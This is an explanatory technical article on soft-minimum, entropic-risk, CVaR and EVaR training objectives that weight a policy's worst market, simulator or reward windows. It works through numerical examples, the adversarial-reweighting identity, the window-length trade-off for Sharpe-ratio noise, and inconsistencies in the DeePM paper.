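# Soft-minimum and entropic risk objectives for training policies against their worst regimes

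## What a worst-regime objective is and why averages are not enough

A worst-regime objective is a training target that scores a decision-making system mainly by its results in the conditions where it does worst. The more common target is the average result over all its training experience. Soft-minimum and entropic risk objectives are smooth versions of the worst-case objective. Their value lies between the average result and the single worst one, and an adjustable number, the temperature, sets how close it is to either end. Howard and Matheson applied the formula to sequential decisions in 1972, as noted in *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (Li, Beirami and colleagues, 2023).

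### Policies, regimes and windows

A policy is a rule that turns what a system observes into what it does next. In *DeePM* (Wood, Roberts and Zohren, 2026), a portfolio study, the policy takes the market information available on a given day and returns a position in each of 50 futures and currency contracts. A robot's policy turns joint readings into motor commands, and a language model's policy turns a prompt into text. A learned policy is a function, usually a neural network, with many adjustable parameters. Training changes those parameters a little at a time to raise a single number, called the objective.

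A regime is a stretch of conditions in which the link between actions and outcomes stays roughly the same. Buying whatever has risen over the past year makes money in a long trend and loses it in a sharp reversal. A gait that works on dry concrete fails on ice. Regimes seldom come with labels or clear start dates, so designers divide the training experience into definable blocks, called windows, and give each one a performance score. Wood and colleagues suggest quarters, while *Trading Strategy Optimization via Textual Gradient* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses calendar years. In other settings, a window may be a task, a simulator setting or one of several reward signals. Windows only approximate regimes, sometimes poorly. For example, a quarter that opens calmly and closes in a crash gets a single score that describes neither half.

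The score can be any number for which higher is better. Traders often use the Sharpe ratio, the mean return divided by the standard deviation of return. CFA Institute's *Sharpe Ratio and the Information Ratio* describes a historical version whose numerator is the average return in excess of the risk-free rate. Wood and colleagues leave out the risk-free rate and annualise the daily ratio by multiplying it by √252, for the 252 trading days in a year. By this formula, a window with a mean daily return of 0.05% and a daily standard deviation of 0.8% has an annualised Sharpe ratio of about 1.0.

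### How an average hides a bad window

Suppose a policy trades through four windows and scores 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0, for a mean of 0.625. During training, a change to the policy raises the best score from 2.0 to 3.0 and lowers the worst from −1.0 to −1.5. The mean rises to 0.75, so training on the mean keeps the change. This is the correct result for that objective, because the mean weights all windows equally and the best window gained 1.0 while the worst lost only 0.5.

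Researchers in multi-task learning and robotics both describe how a high average can hide poor performance in some regimes. Corrado, Huang and Hanna (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Task Sampling*, note that a system learning many tasks can reach a high average return by excelling on the easy ones. *An Active Learning Framework for Efficient Robust Policy Search* (2019) notes that when robots learn in simulation, their average performance across simulator settings can be close to its maximum even though performance drops sharply in some of them.

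Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026), in *RVPO*, call the language-model version "constraint neglect", in which a high reward for correctness makes up for a failure on safety or formatting. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on an average of standardised rewards, it scored 43.1% for communication quality and 12.3% for completeness on HealthBench, a medical benchmark. Those two axes were not the training rewards, so the gap shows that the model performed unevenly but does not prove that a high score on one reward made up for a low score on another.

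Whether a higher average justifies a low score in one regime depends on whether good scores elsewhere can make up for it. An investor who stays in a fund for ten years gets the good quarters along with the bad, so something like the mean may be the right target. It is the wrong target if a single bad quarter forces the investor to sell. Similarly, walking well on flat ground does not make up for a robot's fall down the stairs, and a correct diagnosis does not cancel dangerous advice in the same answer.

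A second problem with averages is that they weight each regime by its share of the training record. If nine windows in ten come from a rising market, a policy that has learned only to hold shares will score well on average, and its result in the tenth window will barely affect the mean. This is how a policy overfits to favourable regimes. Overfitting means learning details of the training data that do not recur. Here those details come from the windows with the highest returns, so the policy's high average depends on conditions that may not recur.

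Yang and colleagues compared several automated methods of writing trading programs, letting each search over one stretch of market history and testing the results on a later stretch. For picking S&P 500 shares, a method called the Island Algorithm ranked second on the search years and nearly last on the later ones, even though the search-years score was already an average over the worst calendar years. Scoring by weak periods removes one reason to rely on strong ones, but it can't ensure that next year will resemble any year in the record.

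### From the minimum to the soft minimum

The crudest remedy is to train on the minimum, the score of the worst window. In the example, the minimum is −1.0, and the change described above would lower it to −1.5, so training would reject the change. But the minimum depends on only one window, so the other three could improve or worsen considerably without affecting it. Corrado and colleagues add that the worst task keeps shifting during training, which makes the objective non-smooth and the training unstable, and that working on one task at a time wastes data when tasks share structure.

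The soft minimum keeps the emphasis on weak windows without these abrupt switches. For B windows with scores s₁ to s_B and a temperature τ greater than zero, Wood and colleagues define it as

SoftMin = −τ log [ (1/B) Σ exp(−s_b / τ) ]

where log is the natural logarithm. The calculation has three steps. Divide each score by τ, reverse its sign and take the exponential, which turns low scores into large numbers. Average those numbers. Then take the logarithm and multiply by −τ, which brings the result back to the scale of the original scores. For the four windows at τ = 1, the exponentials are 0.14, 0.37, 0.61 and 2.72, their average is 0.957, and the soft minimum is 0.04. The window at −1.0 supplies 71% of the total.

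| Summary of the four scores | 2.0, 1.0, 0.5, −1.0 | After the change: 3.0, 1.0, 0.5, −1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.625 | 0.75 |
| Soft minimum, τ = 5 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Soft minimum, τ = 1 | 0.04 | −0.32 |
| Soft minimum, τ = 0.2 | −0.72 | −1.22 |
| Minimum | −1.0 | −1.5 |

Even at τ = 5, where the soft minimum is close to the mean, the change now counts as a slight loss. Using the formula also amounts to training against an adversary that puts more weight on the weak windows.

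Two bounds hold for any set of scores:

minimum ≤ SoftMin ≤ minimum + τ log B, and SoftMin ≤ mean.

The first bound follows from taking the lowest score out of the sum, much as *STLCCP* (2023) does in its proof. The logarithm then contains an average of B terms of the form exp(−(s_b − minimum)/τ). None of these terms exceeds 1, and the worst window's term equals 1, so the average lies between 1/B and 1. Minus τ times its logarithm therefore lies between 0 and τ log B. The bound involving the mean holds because the exponential function is convex, so the average of the exponentials is at least the exponential of the average. When all the windows score the same, the minimum, the soft minimum and the mean are equal. Montero and colleagues note that the soft minimum falls further below the mean as the scores differ more.

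With four windows, log B is about 1.39. At τ = 0.2 the upper bound is −0.72, and the soft minimum nearly equals it because one window dominates the sum. At τ = 5 the same bound is 5.93, which is too loose to be useful, and the mean is the tighter upper bound. The soft minimum can exceed the true minimum by up to τ log B, so a value of −0.72 does not mean that the worst window scored −0.72. Anyone comparing runs with different temperatures or numbers of windows has to allow for this difference.

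The soft minimum approaches the minimum as τ goes to zero and the mean as τ goes to infinity. For large but finite τ, Montero and colleagues derive the approximation mean − variance/(2τ), using the mean and variance of the scores. In the example, the variance is 1.17, and the approximation matches the exact soft minimum of 0.51 at τ = 5. It also matches the exact value of 0.04 at τ = 1, partly by luck. It is useless at τ = 0.2, where it gives −2.30, well below the worst score.

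Entropic risk is the soft minimum with its sign reversed, written in terms of losses instead of scores. It equals τ log of the average of exp(loss/τ), and lowering it is the same as raising the soft minimum of the scores.

### Value-at-risk and CVaR

Value-at-risk, a measure of tail risk from finance, is the smallest loss that no more than a chosen fraction of cases exceed. If each window's loss is minus its score and the fraction is a quarter, the value-at-risk is −0.5, the loss of the window scoring 0.5, since only one window in four does worse. It would still be −0.5 if that worst window had scored −10. Li and colleagues add that value-at-risk is usually non-smooth and non-convex, and so very hard to minimise.

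Conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, is the average loss over a chosen worst fraction of cases, so it depends on how bad those cases are. In the example, the worst half of the scores are 0.5 and −1.0. Their average is −0.25, which gives a CVaR of 0.25 when expressed as a loss. Yang and colleagues use a version of this, the mean of the lowest 30% of window scores. They round the number of windows up, so with four windows they also average the lowest two. *EPOpt* (2016), an early method for simulated robots, applies the same idea by sampling many simulator settings, keeping the runs with the lowest returns and using only those in an ordinary training algorithm.

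CVaR is easier to explain to a risk committee than a soft minimum because its fraction has a plain meaning, unlike τ. However, windows outside the chosen fraction have no effect on CVaR until they drop into it, whereas every window has some effect on the soft minimum. If every score doubles, CVaR doubles as well, but the soft minimum doubles only if τ doubles too. Entropic value-at-risk uses the same exponential average as the soft minimum, but fixes how far an adversary may reweight the cases instead of fixing τ.

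### Notation that can mislead

Many papers use the inverse of the temperature, 1/τ, so large values mean more attention to the worst case. Li and colleagues call it the "tilt", t, and apply it to losses. Montero and colleagues call it the risk coefficient, k, and Corrado and colleagues write it as η. *LogAvgExp Provides a Principled and Performant Global Pooling Operator* (2021) instead uses t for the temperature itself, in a smooth maximum, so t near zero gives the maximum there but the plain average in Li and colleagues' notation.

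Signs need as much care, because papers use different conventions. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026) works with rewards and writes −(1/β) log E[exp(−βX)], where E means the expected value. It notes that the literature has no agreed sign for β. *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) works with costs and writes (1/β) log E[exp(βz)]. When β is positive, both formulas are cautious, the first for rewards and the second for costs. For the four example scores at β = 1, the cost formula gives 1.11, well above the mean. Maximising it would train the policy to favour its best windows, and the mistake would be hard to notice because the code would not crash and the training curve would look healthy.

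The abbreviation "ERM" is ambiguous. Both of those papers use it for the entropic risk measure. Li and colleagues, like most of the machine learning literature, use it for empirical risk minimisation, which means training on the average loss, the practice that entropic risk departs from. Writing both names out in full avoids the confusion.

Portfolio researchers, including Wood and colleagues and Yang and colleagues, apply objectives in this family to quarters or years of market history. In simulated control, successors to *EPOpt* include *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2025), which trains walking-robot policies at five CVaR levels. Language-model researchers apply these objectives to individual reward signals, as Montero and colleagues do, or to prompts grouped by difficulty, as in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven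 Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026).

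## How the soft minimum acts as an adversary that reweights windows

Training follows the gradient of the soft minimum, which is a weighted average of the gradients of the window scores, with the largest weights on the lowest scores. The same weights solve an optimisation problem in which an adversary chooses how much each window counts and tries to make the policy look as bad as possible.

### The gradient as a weighted average

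Write A for the average inside the logarithm, so that A = (1/B) Σ exp(−s_b/τ) and SoftMin = −τ log A. Let ∇ stand for the gradient with respect to the policy's parameters. Each exponential has the gradient −(1/τ) exp(−s_b/τ) ∇s_b. Differentiating the logarithm divides the averaged result by A, and the factors −τ and −1/τ cancel. This leaves

∇SoftMin = Σ q_b ∇s_b, where q_b = exp(−s_b/τ) / Σ_j exp(−s_j/τ).

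The adversarial weights q_b are positive and sum to one. Li and colleagues prove the same result for losses and give the weights in a second form, which for scores becomes q_b = (1/B) exp(−(s_b − SoftMin)/τ). A window whose score equals the soft minimum therefore has weight 1/B, as in a plain average, while lower-scoring windows have more weight and higher-scoring windows have less.

For four windows scoring 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0, the weights at τ = 1 are 0.035, 0.096, 0.158 and 0.710. The soft minimum is 0.044. Only the window scoring −1.0 is below it, so only that window gets more weight than the 0.25 it would have in the mean.

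The weights depend only on the gaps between scores. The ratio of two weights is exp(gap/τ), so a window that scores τ lower than another counts about 2.7 times as much. If a policy loses the same amount in every quarter, all quarters get equal weight, and the soft minimum has the same gradient as the mean.

The weights can also be used to estimate how a small change to the policy will affect the objective. Raising the best score by 1.0 and lowering the worst by 0.5 should change the soft minimum by about 0.035 × 1.0 − 0.710 × 0.5, or −0.32. It actually falls by 0.36, more than estimated, because the worst window's weight rises from 0.71 to 0.81 as its score falls.

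Giving the worst window a large weight does not guarantee that it improves. The weights multiply gradients, and some windows' scores respond much more strongly to the parameters than others. A window with a weight of 0.1 can still determine the direction of the update if its gradient is twenty times as long as the worst window's.

### The reweighting identity

The adversary needs some restraint, since an opponent free to choose any weights would put everything on the worst window and bring back the hard minimum. The soft minimum restrains it with a charge based on KL divergence. For weights Q = (q₁, …, q_B) and equal starting weights P, the divergence is

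KL(Q‖P) = Σ q_b log(B q_b).

It is zero when every weight is 1/B and reaches its largest value, log B, when one window has all the weight. The identity is then

SoftMin = the minimum over Q of [ Σ q_b s_b + τ KL(Q‖P) ].

Mathematicians call this the Gibbs or Donsker–Varadhan variational principle. Wood and colleagues derive it for trading windows with a Lagrange multiplier, but a little algebra is enough:

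1. Take the logarithm of the weights in the gradient, now written q*_b. This gives log(B q*_b) = (SoftMin − s_b)/τ, so s_b = SoftMin − τ log(B q*_b).
2. Average both sides using any weights Q. The Q-average score equals SoftMin − τ Σ q_b log(B q*_b).
3. Add the charge τ KL(Q‖P). The factors of B cancel, and the total is SoftMin + τ Σ q_b log(q_b/q*_b), which is SoftMin + τ KL(Q‖q*).
4. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when its two sets of weights match. The smallest possible total is therefore SoftMin, and the adversary reaches it only by choosing q*.

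The four windows confirm the result. At τ = 1, the adversary could choose among these weights, or any others:

| Weights on 2.0, 1.0, 0.5, −1.0 | Weighted score | KL divergence | Total at τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 each | 0.625 | 0 | 0.625 |
| 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5 | −0.250 | 0.693 | 0.443 |
| 0, 0, 0, 1 | −1.000 | 1.386 | 0.386 |
| 0.035, 0.096, 0.158, 0.710 | −0.464 | 0.508 | 0.044 |

Putting all the weight on the worst window gives the lowest weighted score but a large divergence penalty. The soft-minimum weights give a higher weighted score, −0.464, but a much smaller penalty, so the total of score and penalty is lower.

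Step 3 also explains the gap between the mean and the soft minimum. With equal weights the total is the mean, so the mean exceeds the soft minimum by τ KL(P‖q*), which is 0.581 in the example. Li and colleagues state the equivalent result for losses and read it as a form of regularisation, in which training minimises the average loss plus a penalty on uneven weights.

The adversary cannot distinguish a bad regime from a window that went badly by chance. Wood and colleagues illustrate the reweighting with artificial Sharpe ratios, 85% of them from a normal regime with a mean of 1.0 and 15% from a crisis regime with a mean of −2.0 and a standard deviation of 1.4. The plain average is 0.55, but the robust value is −4.37, far below the crisis regime's own mean, because exponential weighting puts more weight on the crisis regime and, within it, on the lowest draws. With real data, some of those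 draws would be bad luck that no change in policy could prevent.

### A charge for reweighting, or a budget

The adversary in the identity incurs a penalty of τ for each unit of divergence, with no limit on the total divergence. If each loss is defined as minus a score, the adversary maximises the weighted loss minus τ KL(Q‖P), and the maximum value is the entropic risk.

Entropic value-at-risk (EVaR) sets a fixed limit on how far the adversary can shift the weights, but doesn't penalize shifts within that limit. *An Analytical Study of Norms and Banach Spaces* (Ahmadi-Javid and Pichler, 2017) gives EVaR at confidence level α as the largest weighted loss among all weights Q with KL(Q‖P) ≤ −log(1−α). At α = 0 the limit is zero, so EVaR is the average loss. Raising α raises the limit.

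They also give an equivalent formula that uses entropic risk:

EVaR_α = the infimum over τ > 0 of [ entropic risk at τ − τ log(1−α) ].

The identity shows why. For any weights within the budget, the weighted loss is at most the entropic risk plus τ times the weights' divergence, and that divergence is at most −log(1−α). The entropic risk minus τ log(1−α) is therefore an upper bound on EVaR at every temperature. The bound is exact when the divergence of the soft-minimum weights at that temperature equals the budget. *Robust Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty* (Ganguly and Křetínský, 2026) describes the inverse temperature as the multiplier on the KL constraint. The temperature itself is the rate at which the expected loss the adversary can cause increases with the budget.

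In the example, the weights at τ = 1 have a divergence of 0.508. A budget of that size corresponds to α = 1 − exp(−0.508), or about 0.40, and the EVaR at that level is 0.464. Other temperatures give looser bounds on the same quantity:

| τ | Entropic risk | Upper bound on EVaR at α ≈ 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.723 | 0.824 |
| 0.5 | 0.341 | 0.595 |
| 1 | −0.044 | 0.464 |
| 2 | −0.324 | 0.692 |
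| 5 | −0.506 | 2.034 |

At τ = 5 the bound is twice the loss of the worst window, so it is uninformative. The bound is exact only at τ = 1, because the divergence of the soft-minimum weights falls steadily as the temperature rises and so equals the budget at only one temperature.

Delbaen (2015), in *Remark on the Paper "Entropic Value-at-Risk"*, describes the same relationship in terms of utility, where higher is better, as with scores. EVaR is then the supremum of a family of entropic utilities, each adjusted for the confidence level. For windows, this means computing SoftMin + τ log(1−α) at every temperature τ and taking the highest value.

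The difference between a penalty and a budget matters during training because the scores change. At τ = 1, the original scores imply a budget of 0.508. If the policy changes and the scores become 3.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.5, the same temperature implies a budget of 0.752 and an α of about 0.53. If training instead halves each original score's distance from the mean, the implied budget drops to 0.150 and α to about 0.14. A fixed τ therefore reweights the windows more strongly when a policy's results are uneven, and less strongly as they even out.

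EVaR keeps the budget fixed and adjusts the temperature. When the distances from the mean halve, the best τ also halves, from 1 to 0.5, and the weights stay as uneven as before. This is useful if the remaining differences reflect real weaknesses. If they are mostly noise, the EVaR adversary still uses its full budget to reweight windows based on them, while a fixed temperature largely ignores gaps much smaller than τ. Neither behaviour is better in general, but the α that corresponds to a fixed τ changes during training, so a single reported α describes only one moment of the run.

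### DeePM's claim of equivalence

In the main text of the DeePM paper, Wood and colleagues call their SoftMin term "mathematically equivalent" to minimising the dual form of EVaR. Their appendix supports only the weaker claim that the term is a "surrogate" for EVaR. There they derive the penalised identity, derive EVaR separately as an infimum over temperatures, and conclude that a fixed τ selects one member of the entropic family, up to an additive constant. The weaker claim is correct. For a fixed α, the constant −τ log(1−α) does not affect the gradient, but leaving out the search over τ changes the weights and therefore the gradient.

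The two objectives can still lead to the same policy. Suppose that minimising the EVaR formula over the policy and the temperature together gives a best pair with a positive temperature τ*. The policy in that pair must also minimise entropic risk at τ*, since otherwise another policy would lower the EVaR formula's value at the same temperature. However, nobody knows τ* before training.

The reverse does not always hold. A policy that minimises entropic risk at a fixed τ has a zero EVaR gradient at the α implied by its final window weights. If the losses are convex in the policy's parameters, it is also the best policy for that α. Sharpe ratios produced by a neural network lack this convexity, so the policy may be only one of many stationary points.

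Li and colleagues also blur this distinction, though more briefly. They describe their objective as constrained to a KL ball, the set of all weights within a fixed divergence, but the equation that follows uses a penalty instead of a fixed constraint.

DeePM also defines α inconsistently. In the review of earlier work, Wood and colleagues first define EVaR with the term −log α, where a small α is cautious, but in the next equation they set the budget to −log(1−α), where a large α is cautious. The definitions agree only at α = 0.5. At α = 0.95, the first gives a budget of 0.05, which is almost the plain average, and the second gives 3.0. DeePM's appendix uses 1−α throughout, as do Ahmadi-Javid and Pichler. Ganguly and Křetínský consistently use −log α, so their α is one minus the usual confidence level.

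DeePM's training procedure also departs from the identity for a reason unrelated to EVaR. Wood and colleagues divide the B windows into G groups and normalise the weights within each group, so every group keeps a total weight of 1/G. With more than one group, the adversary can move weight within a group but not between groups. Suppose the four example windows form two pairs, 2.0 with −1.0 and 1.0 with 0.5. At τ = 1, the worst window then has a weight of 0.48, compared with 0.71 when all four are normalised together. The objective becomes the average of two soft minima, 0.18, which is higher than the single soft minimum of 0.04. If one group contained most of the bad windows, grouping would weaken the adversary considerably.

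### When EVaR becomes the worst case

The adversary needs a divergence of log B to put all its weight on one of B equally weighted windows. Once its budget, −log(1−α), reaches log B, which happens when α ≥ 1 − 1/B, EVaR equals the loss of the worst window. Ahmadi-Javid and Pichler prove more generally that EVaR equals the worst loss exactly when the probability of that loss is at least 1−α. With a smaller budget, the adversary uses all of it.

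With 64 windows the threshold is 0.984, so the common confidence level of 95% still gives a smooth objective. With 20 windows, or five years of quarterly windows, the threshold is 0.95, so 95% EVaR equals the hard minimum and has all the problems of training on one window at a time. The threshold is lower if several windows tie for worst. A confidence level used in daily risk management, where a sample may hold thousands of days, can be far too high for a few dozen windows.

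### How CVaR limits the weights

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) also has an adversary, which is limited by a cap on each weight. At confidence level α, no window can have a weight above 1/((1−α)B). The adversary gives the worst windows this maximum until the weights add up to one, and gives every other window a weight of zero.

For the four example windows at α = 0.5, the cap is 0.5, the weights are 0, 0, 0.5 and 0.5, and CVaR is 0.25. EVaR at the same level has a divergence budget of log 2, or 0.693. Its weights are about 0.02, 0.07, 0.12 and 0.79, and its value is 0.63. EVaR is never below CVaR at the same level, because the CVaR cap limits each weight to 1/(1−α) times its starting value, which keeps the divergence within −log(1−α). The EVaR adversary can therefore always choose the CVaR weights, and may find worse ones.

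The cap partly protects against a single misleading window. With 64 windows and α = 0.9, CVaR gives no window more than about 16% of the weight, so it spreads the weight over at least seven windows. At the same level, EVaR's budget allows up to 70% on one window if the other 63 score about the same as one another. A data error or a one-off event in that window could dominate an EVaR update.

The drawback of this protection is that CVaR ignores windows outside the chosen fraction. Ahmadi-Javid and Fallah-Tafti (2017), in *Portfolio Optimization with Entropic Value-at-Risk*, note that EVaR is strongly monotone, unlike value-at-risk and CVaR. In practice, a change in any window's score changes EVaR as long as α is below the worst-case threshold.

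Because of this sensitivity, EVaR falls towards CVaR as the results outside the tail become extremely good, which Ahmadi-Javid and Pichler show under mild conditions. Suppose the two best example windows scored 1,000 each. At α = 0.5 the adversary would use nearly all its budget to move weight away from them and have almost none left to favour the score of −1.0 over 0.5. EVaR would fall from 0.63 to about 0.25, although neither weak window had improved. Good windows can therefore still make up for bad ones under EVaR, but only to a limited extent.

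### Coherence and the units of the score

Financial theorists call a risk measure coherent if it meets four conditions, which Ahmadi-Javid and Pichler state for losses:

- Adding a fixed amount to every loss adds the same amount to the risk.
- A position whose losses are never higher than another's has no more risk.
- The risk of two positions combined is no more than the sum of their separate risks.
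- Multiplying every loss by a positive number multiplies the risk by that number.

EVaR and CVaR meet all four conditions. Entropic risk meets the conditions on fixed amounts and ordering but fails the other two. When the four example scores are doubled, the soft minimum at τ = 1 falls from 0.044 to −0.68 instead of doubling to 0.088, while EVaR at α ≈ 0.40 doubles from 0.464 to 0.928. The same numbers show why entropic risk fails the condition on combined positions, since two copies of one position carry more than twice the entropic risk of one copy.

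In a training objective, the effect of a temperature τ therefore depends on the units of the score. Annualising a daily Sharpe ratio multiplies it by about 15.9. With τ = 1 and annual scores, the worst window in the example has about 20 times the weight of the best. With the same τ and daily scores, it has only 1.2 times the weight, and training is close to maximising the mean. EVaR avoids this problem because its infimum adjusts τ automatically.

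Coherence is not always an advantage, though. Foellmer and Weber, in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures*, call it less financially compelling than convexity, the weaker requirement that a mix of acceptable positions is also acceptable. Coherence also requires every multiple of an acceptable position to be acceptable, however large the multiple. *Sensitivity to large losses and ρ-arbitrage* (2022) cites evidence that people become more risk-averse when losses are large, and traces the introduction of convex risk measures to early doubts about this scaling condition. Entropic risk is convex and becomes more cautious as losses grow, which may be what an investor wants when the losses are sums of money.

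That argument is weak when the score is a Sharpe ratio. Doubling every position doubles both the mean and the standard deviation of returns, so the ratio stays the same before market-impact costs. Coherence over window scores also doesn't guarantee anything about combining portfolios, because the Sharpe ratio of a combined portfolio is not the sum of the separate ratios. Wood and colleagues present DeePM as linking deep learning to coherent risk measures. Even if they replaced the fixed τ with a true EVaR, the coherence would apply to window scores and not to the money in the portfolio. The main practical benefit would be that the score's units no longer mattered.

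### Where these objectives came from

Howard and Matheson applied the formula to sequential decisions in 1972. Li and colleagues describe a separate line of work from the same year, in which Kort and Bertsekas used the exponential average to smooth problems that involve a maximum. Statisticians and probability theorists already used the same reweighting, called exponential tilting, to simulate rare events and bound their probability.

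EVaR comes from one of those bounds, the Chernoff inequality, which states that the probability of a loss of at least z is at most exp(−z/τ) times the average of exp(loss/τ), for any positive τ. Setting the right-hand side to 1−α and solving for z gives entropic risk − τ log(1−α), which is an upper bound on value-at-risk. *Entropic Value-at-Risk* (Ahmadi-Javid, 2012) defines EVaR as the tightest of these bounds, connects it to KL divergence, and uses that connection to define a wider class of coherent risk measures that includes CVaR. According to the paper, some large optimisation problems that are intractable with CVaR can be solved efficiently with EVaR.

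In *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization* (2020), Li, Beirami and colleagues brought the formula into general machine learning as a family of objectives with an adjustable tilt, the inverse of the temperature. For a class of simple models that includes linear and logistic regression, they prove that raising a positive tilt never increases the trained model's highest loss and never lowers its average loss. The proof does not cover neural network policies.

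They also allow a negative tilt, which gives high losses less weight. In a drug-discovery regression task, they replaced 40% of the training targets with random values. Training on the average loss gave a test error of 2.83, while a tilt of −2 gave 1.10, close to the 1.07 achieved by training only on the clean examples. Worst-regime training would have concentrated on the corrupted examples. A high loss can come from a difficult regime or from bad data, and the formula treats both alike, so whoever chooses the sign of the tilt has to judge which is more likely.

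The framework also covers groups of examples, such as windows. It first combines the losses within each group and then applies a tilt across groups, with each group's starting weight proportional to its size. If a record contains a full year and a single quarter as separate windows, this version starts the year with four times the quarter's weight, whereas the soft minimum as Wood and colleagues define it starts both at 1/B. The two versions therefore start from different assumptions about how common each regime is, and the divergence measures how far the adversary moves from those starting weights.

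### Regimes the adversary cannot reach

All of these adversaries can only reweight windows already in the training record. Ganguly and Křetínský identify this as a safety problem for EVaR. KL divergence is infinite for any distribution that gives weight to an outcome with zero probability in the original, so an adversary with a finite budget cannot include that outcome. In a numerical test, they gave a disaster zero probability and found that raising its loss from 50 to 1,000 did not change EVaR.

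Their alternative uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move from one outcome to another. The adversary can then assign probability to an outcome absent from the record if it is close enough to a recorded one. In the same test, the resulting risk measure rose by 807.5. This approach needs a distance between outcomes, which is easy to define for a robot's position or a wind speed but much harder for market history. Someone would have to decide how far an ordinary quarter is from a crisis that has never happened, and what the policy would have scored in that crisis.

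## Choosing the windows, the score and the share given to the average

An adversary that reweights windows can correct only the weaknesses that show up in the windows' scores. The designer therefore has to decide what a window contains, how long it lasts, what its score measures and how much weight the average keeps.

### What counts as a window

Simulators make it easiest to limit each window to one regime, because the designer chooses the settings, as in *EPOpt* and its successors. Extra runs at the same settings then make the score more precise. Tasks also come with labels, but one task can include several regimes. A robot learning to open doors may score well overall because it opens light doors, even if it fails on heavy ones.

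Groups based on prompt difficulty are less stable. If the model's success rate defines difficulty, prompts change groups as the model learns, and the hardest group can keep a low score even while the model improves on the prompts that started there. When the windows are reward channels, they all cover the same answers, so reweighting them changes how much each criterion counts but not the mix of prompts.

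Calendar blocks of market history are easy to define and hard to adjust in a strategy's favour, but they rarely line up with regimes. Suppose a policy's true annualised Sharpe ratio is 2.0 except during one bad three-month stretch, when it is −3.0, and volatility is constant. A calendar year containing that stretch has a true ratio of about 0.75, which looks respectable. Quarterly windows show the −3.0 if they line up with the stretch. If it falls half in one quarter and half in the next, both quarters have a true ratio of about −0.5, which understates how badly the policy failed.

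Alignment matters less with overlapping windows, since one of them is likely to fit the bad stretch closely. Portfolio Optimizer's *The Sharpe Stability Ratio* describes a measure built on overlapping subperiods, because a single full-period ratio cannot distinguish persistent skill from one exceptional stretch. But overlapping windows reuse the same data. *Squeezed Covariance Matrix Estimation* (2025) compares portfolio methods by their rolling 36-month Sharpe ratios and has to correct its statistical tests for the serial correlation that the overlap creates. If such windows advance one month at a time, one terrible month lowers the scores of 36 windows.

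Wood and colleagues score periods that do not overlap. Each training sequence in DeePM covers 84 trading days. The first 21 only warm up the network's internal memory, and the remaining 63, about three months of trading, produce the score.

### Window length and the noise in a Sharpe ratio

Short windows isolate regimes better, but their scores are noisier. Lo (2002), in *The Statistics of Sharpe Ratios*, worked out how large the error is. For n independent, normally distributed returns, the derivation has three steps:

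1. The sample mean has an error variance of σ²/n, where σ is the true standard deviation. Dividing by σ turns this into a contribution of 1/n to the variance of the ratio.
2. The sample standard deviation has an error variance of about σ²/(2n). A small error in it changes the ratio by SR/σ times that error, where SR is the true ratio, so it contributes SR²/(2n).
3. The two errors are independent for normal returns, so their contributions add up: Var(estimated SR) ≈ (1 + SR²/2)/n.

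These quantities are all per observation, so with daily returns SR is the daily ratio. *Post Selection Estimation of Sharpe Ratios* (2026) puts its realistic ceiling at around 0.16, or 2.5 annualised, and even at that level the SR² term adds less than 1% to the standard error. Annualising multiplies the error by √252, so the annualised standard error is very close to √(252/n), or one divided by the square root of the window's length in years. It is 2.0 for 63 trading days and 1.0 for a full year.

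The table applies this to a policy whose true Sharpe ratio is always 1.0, so every difference between its windows is luck.

| Window length | Standard error | Chance of a negative score | Expected worst score over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 days | 3.5 | 39% | about −7.0 |
| 63 days | 2.0 | 31% | about −2.7 |
| 126 days | 1.4 | 24% | about −1.2 |
| 252 days | 1.0 | 16% | about −0.2 |

We should therefore expect even a policy with no weak regime to have a quarterly score near −2.7 in any five-year record. How much these chance low scores distort the adversarial weights depends on the temperature.

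Real returns are not normal, but this has a fairly small effect on the standard error. A 2017 presentation from QWAFAFEW, a society for quantitative investors, gives an extension by Mertens that includes terms for skewness (lopsidedness) and kurtosis (heaviness of the tails). With a skewness of −1 and a kurtosis of 10, compared with 0 and 3 for normal returns, the quarterly standard error for a policy with a true annual ratio of 1.0 rises from 2.0 to 2.07.

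Serial correlation can distort the scores more. Lo shows that multiplying a monthly Sharpe ratio by √12 gives the correct annual ratio only in very special circumstances, and finds that serial correlation can overstate a hedge fund's annual ratio by as much as 65%. Multiplying every window's score by a constant such as √252 does not change their ranking, but it overstates some scores more than others if returns are more serially correlated in some windows.

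The best window length depends on how long regimes last. For the policy with a true ratio of 2.0 in normal quarters and −3.0 in a bad one, quarterly windows give a gap of 5.0 between a bad window and a normal one. The standard error of the difference between two quarterly scores is 2.0 × √2, or 2.8, so the gap is 1.8 standard errors. Annual windows shrink the gap to 1.25 and the standard error to 1.4, so the gap is 0.9 standard errors. Monthly windows keep the gap at 5.0 but raise the standard error to 4.9, so the gap is 1.0 standard errors.

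The same pattern holds whenever volatility is constant. Lengthening a window reduces the noise and leaves the gap unchanged until the window is as long as the regime. After that, the gap shrinks in inverse proportion to the window's length, while the noise shrinks only in inverse proportion to its square root. The window should therefore be about as long as the shortest regime that matters. Poor alignment weakens this advantage. If the bad stretch is split evenly between two quarters, each quarter's gap is 2.5, or 0.9 standard errors, which is no better than an annual window that contains the whole stretch.

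Longer windows also give the adversary fewer to choose from. Yang and colleagues use daily data from 2018 to 2025 and reserve the last quarter for testing, which leaves about six calendar years for the search. Their worst-30% objective then depends on just two of those years.

Simulators largely avoid this dilemma because a designer can reduce the noise in a score by running the same setting more often, which is impossible for a historical period such as the first quarter of 2020.

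### Raw score or regret

A policy can score low in a regime because it performs badly there or because even the best achievable score is low. Regret, which is the best achievable score in a regime minus the policy's score there, distinguishes the two cases. To train on regret, the designer replaces each score with the negative of its regret and takes the soft minimum as before.

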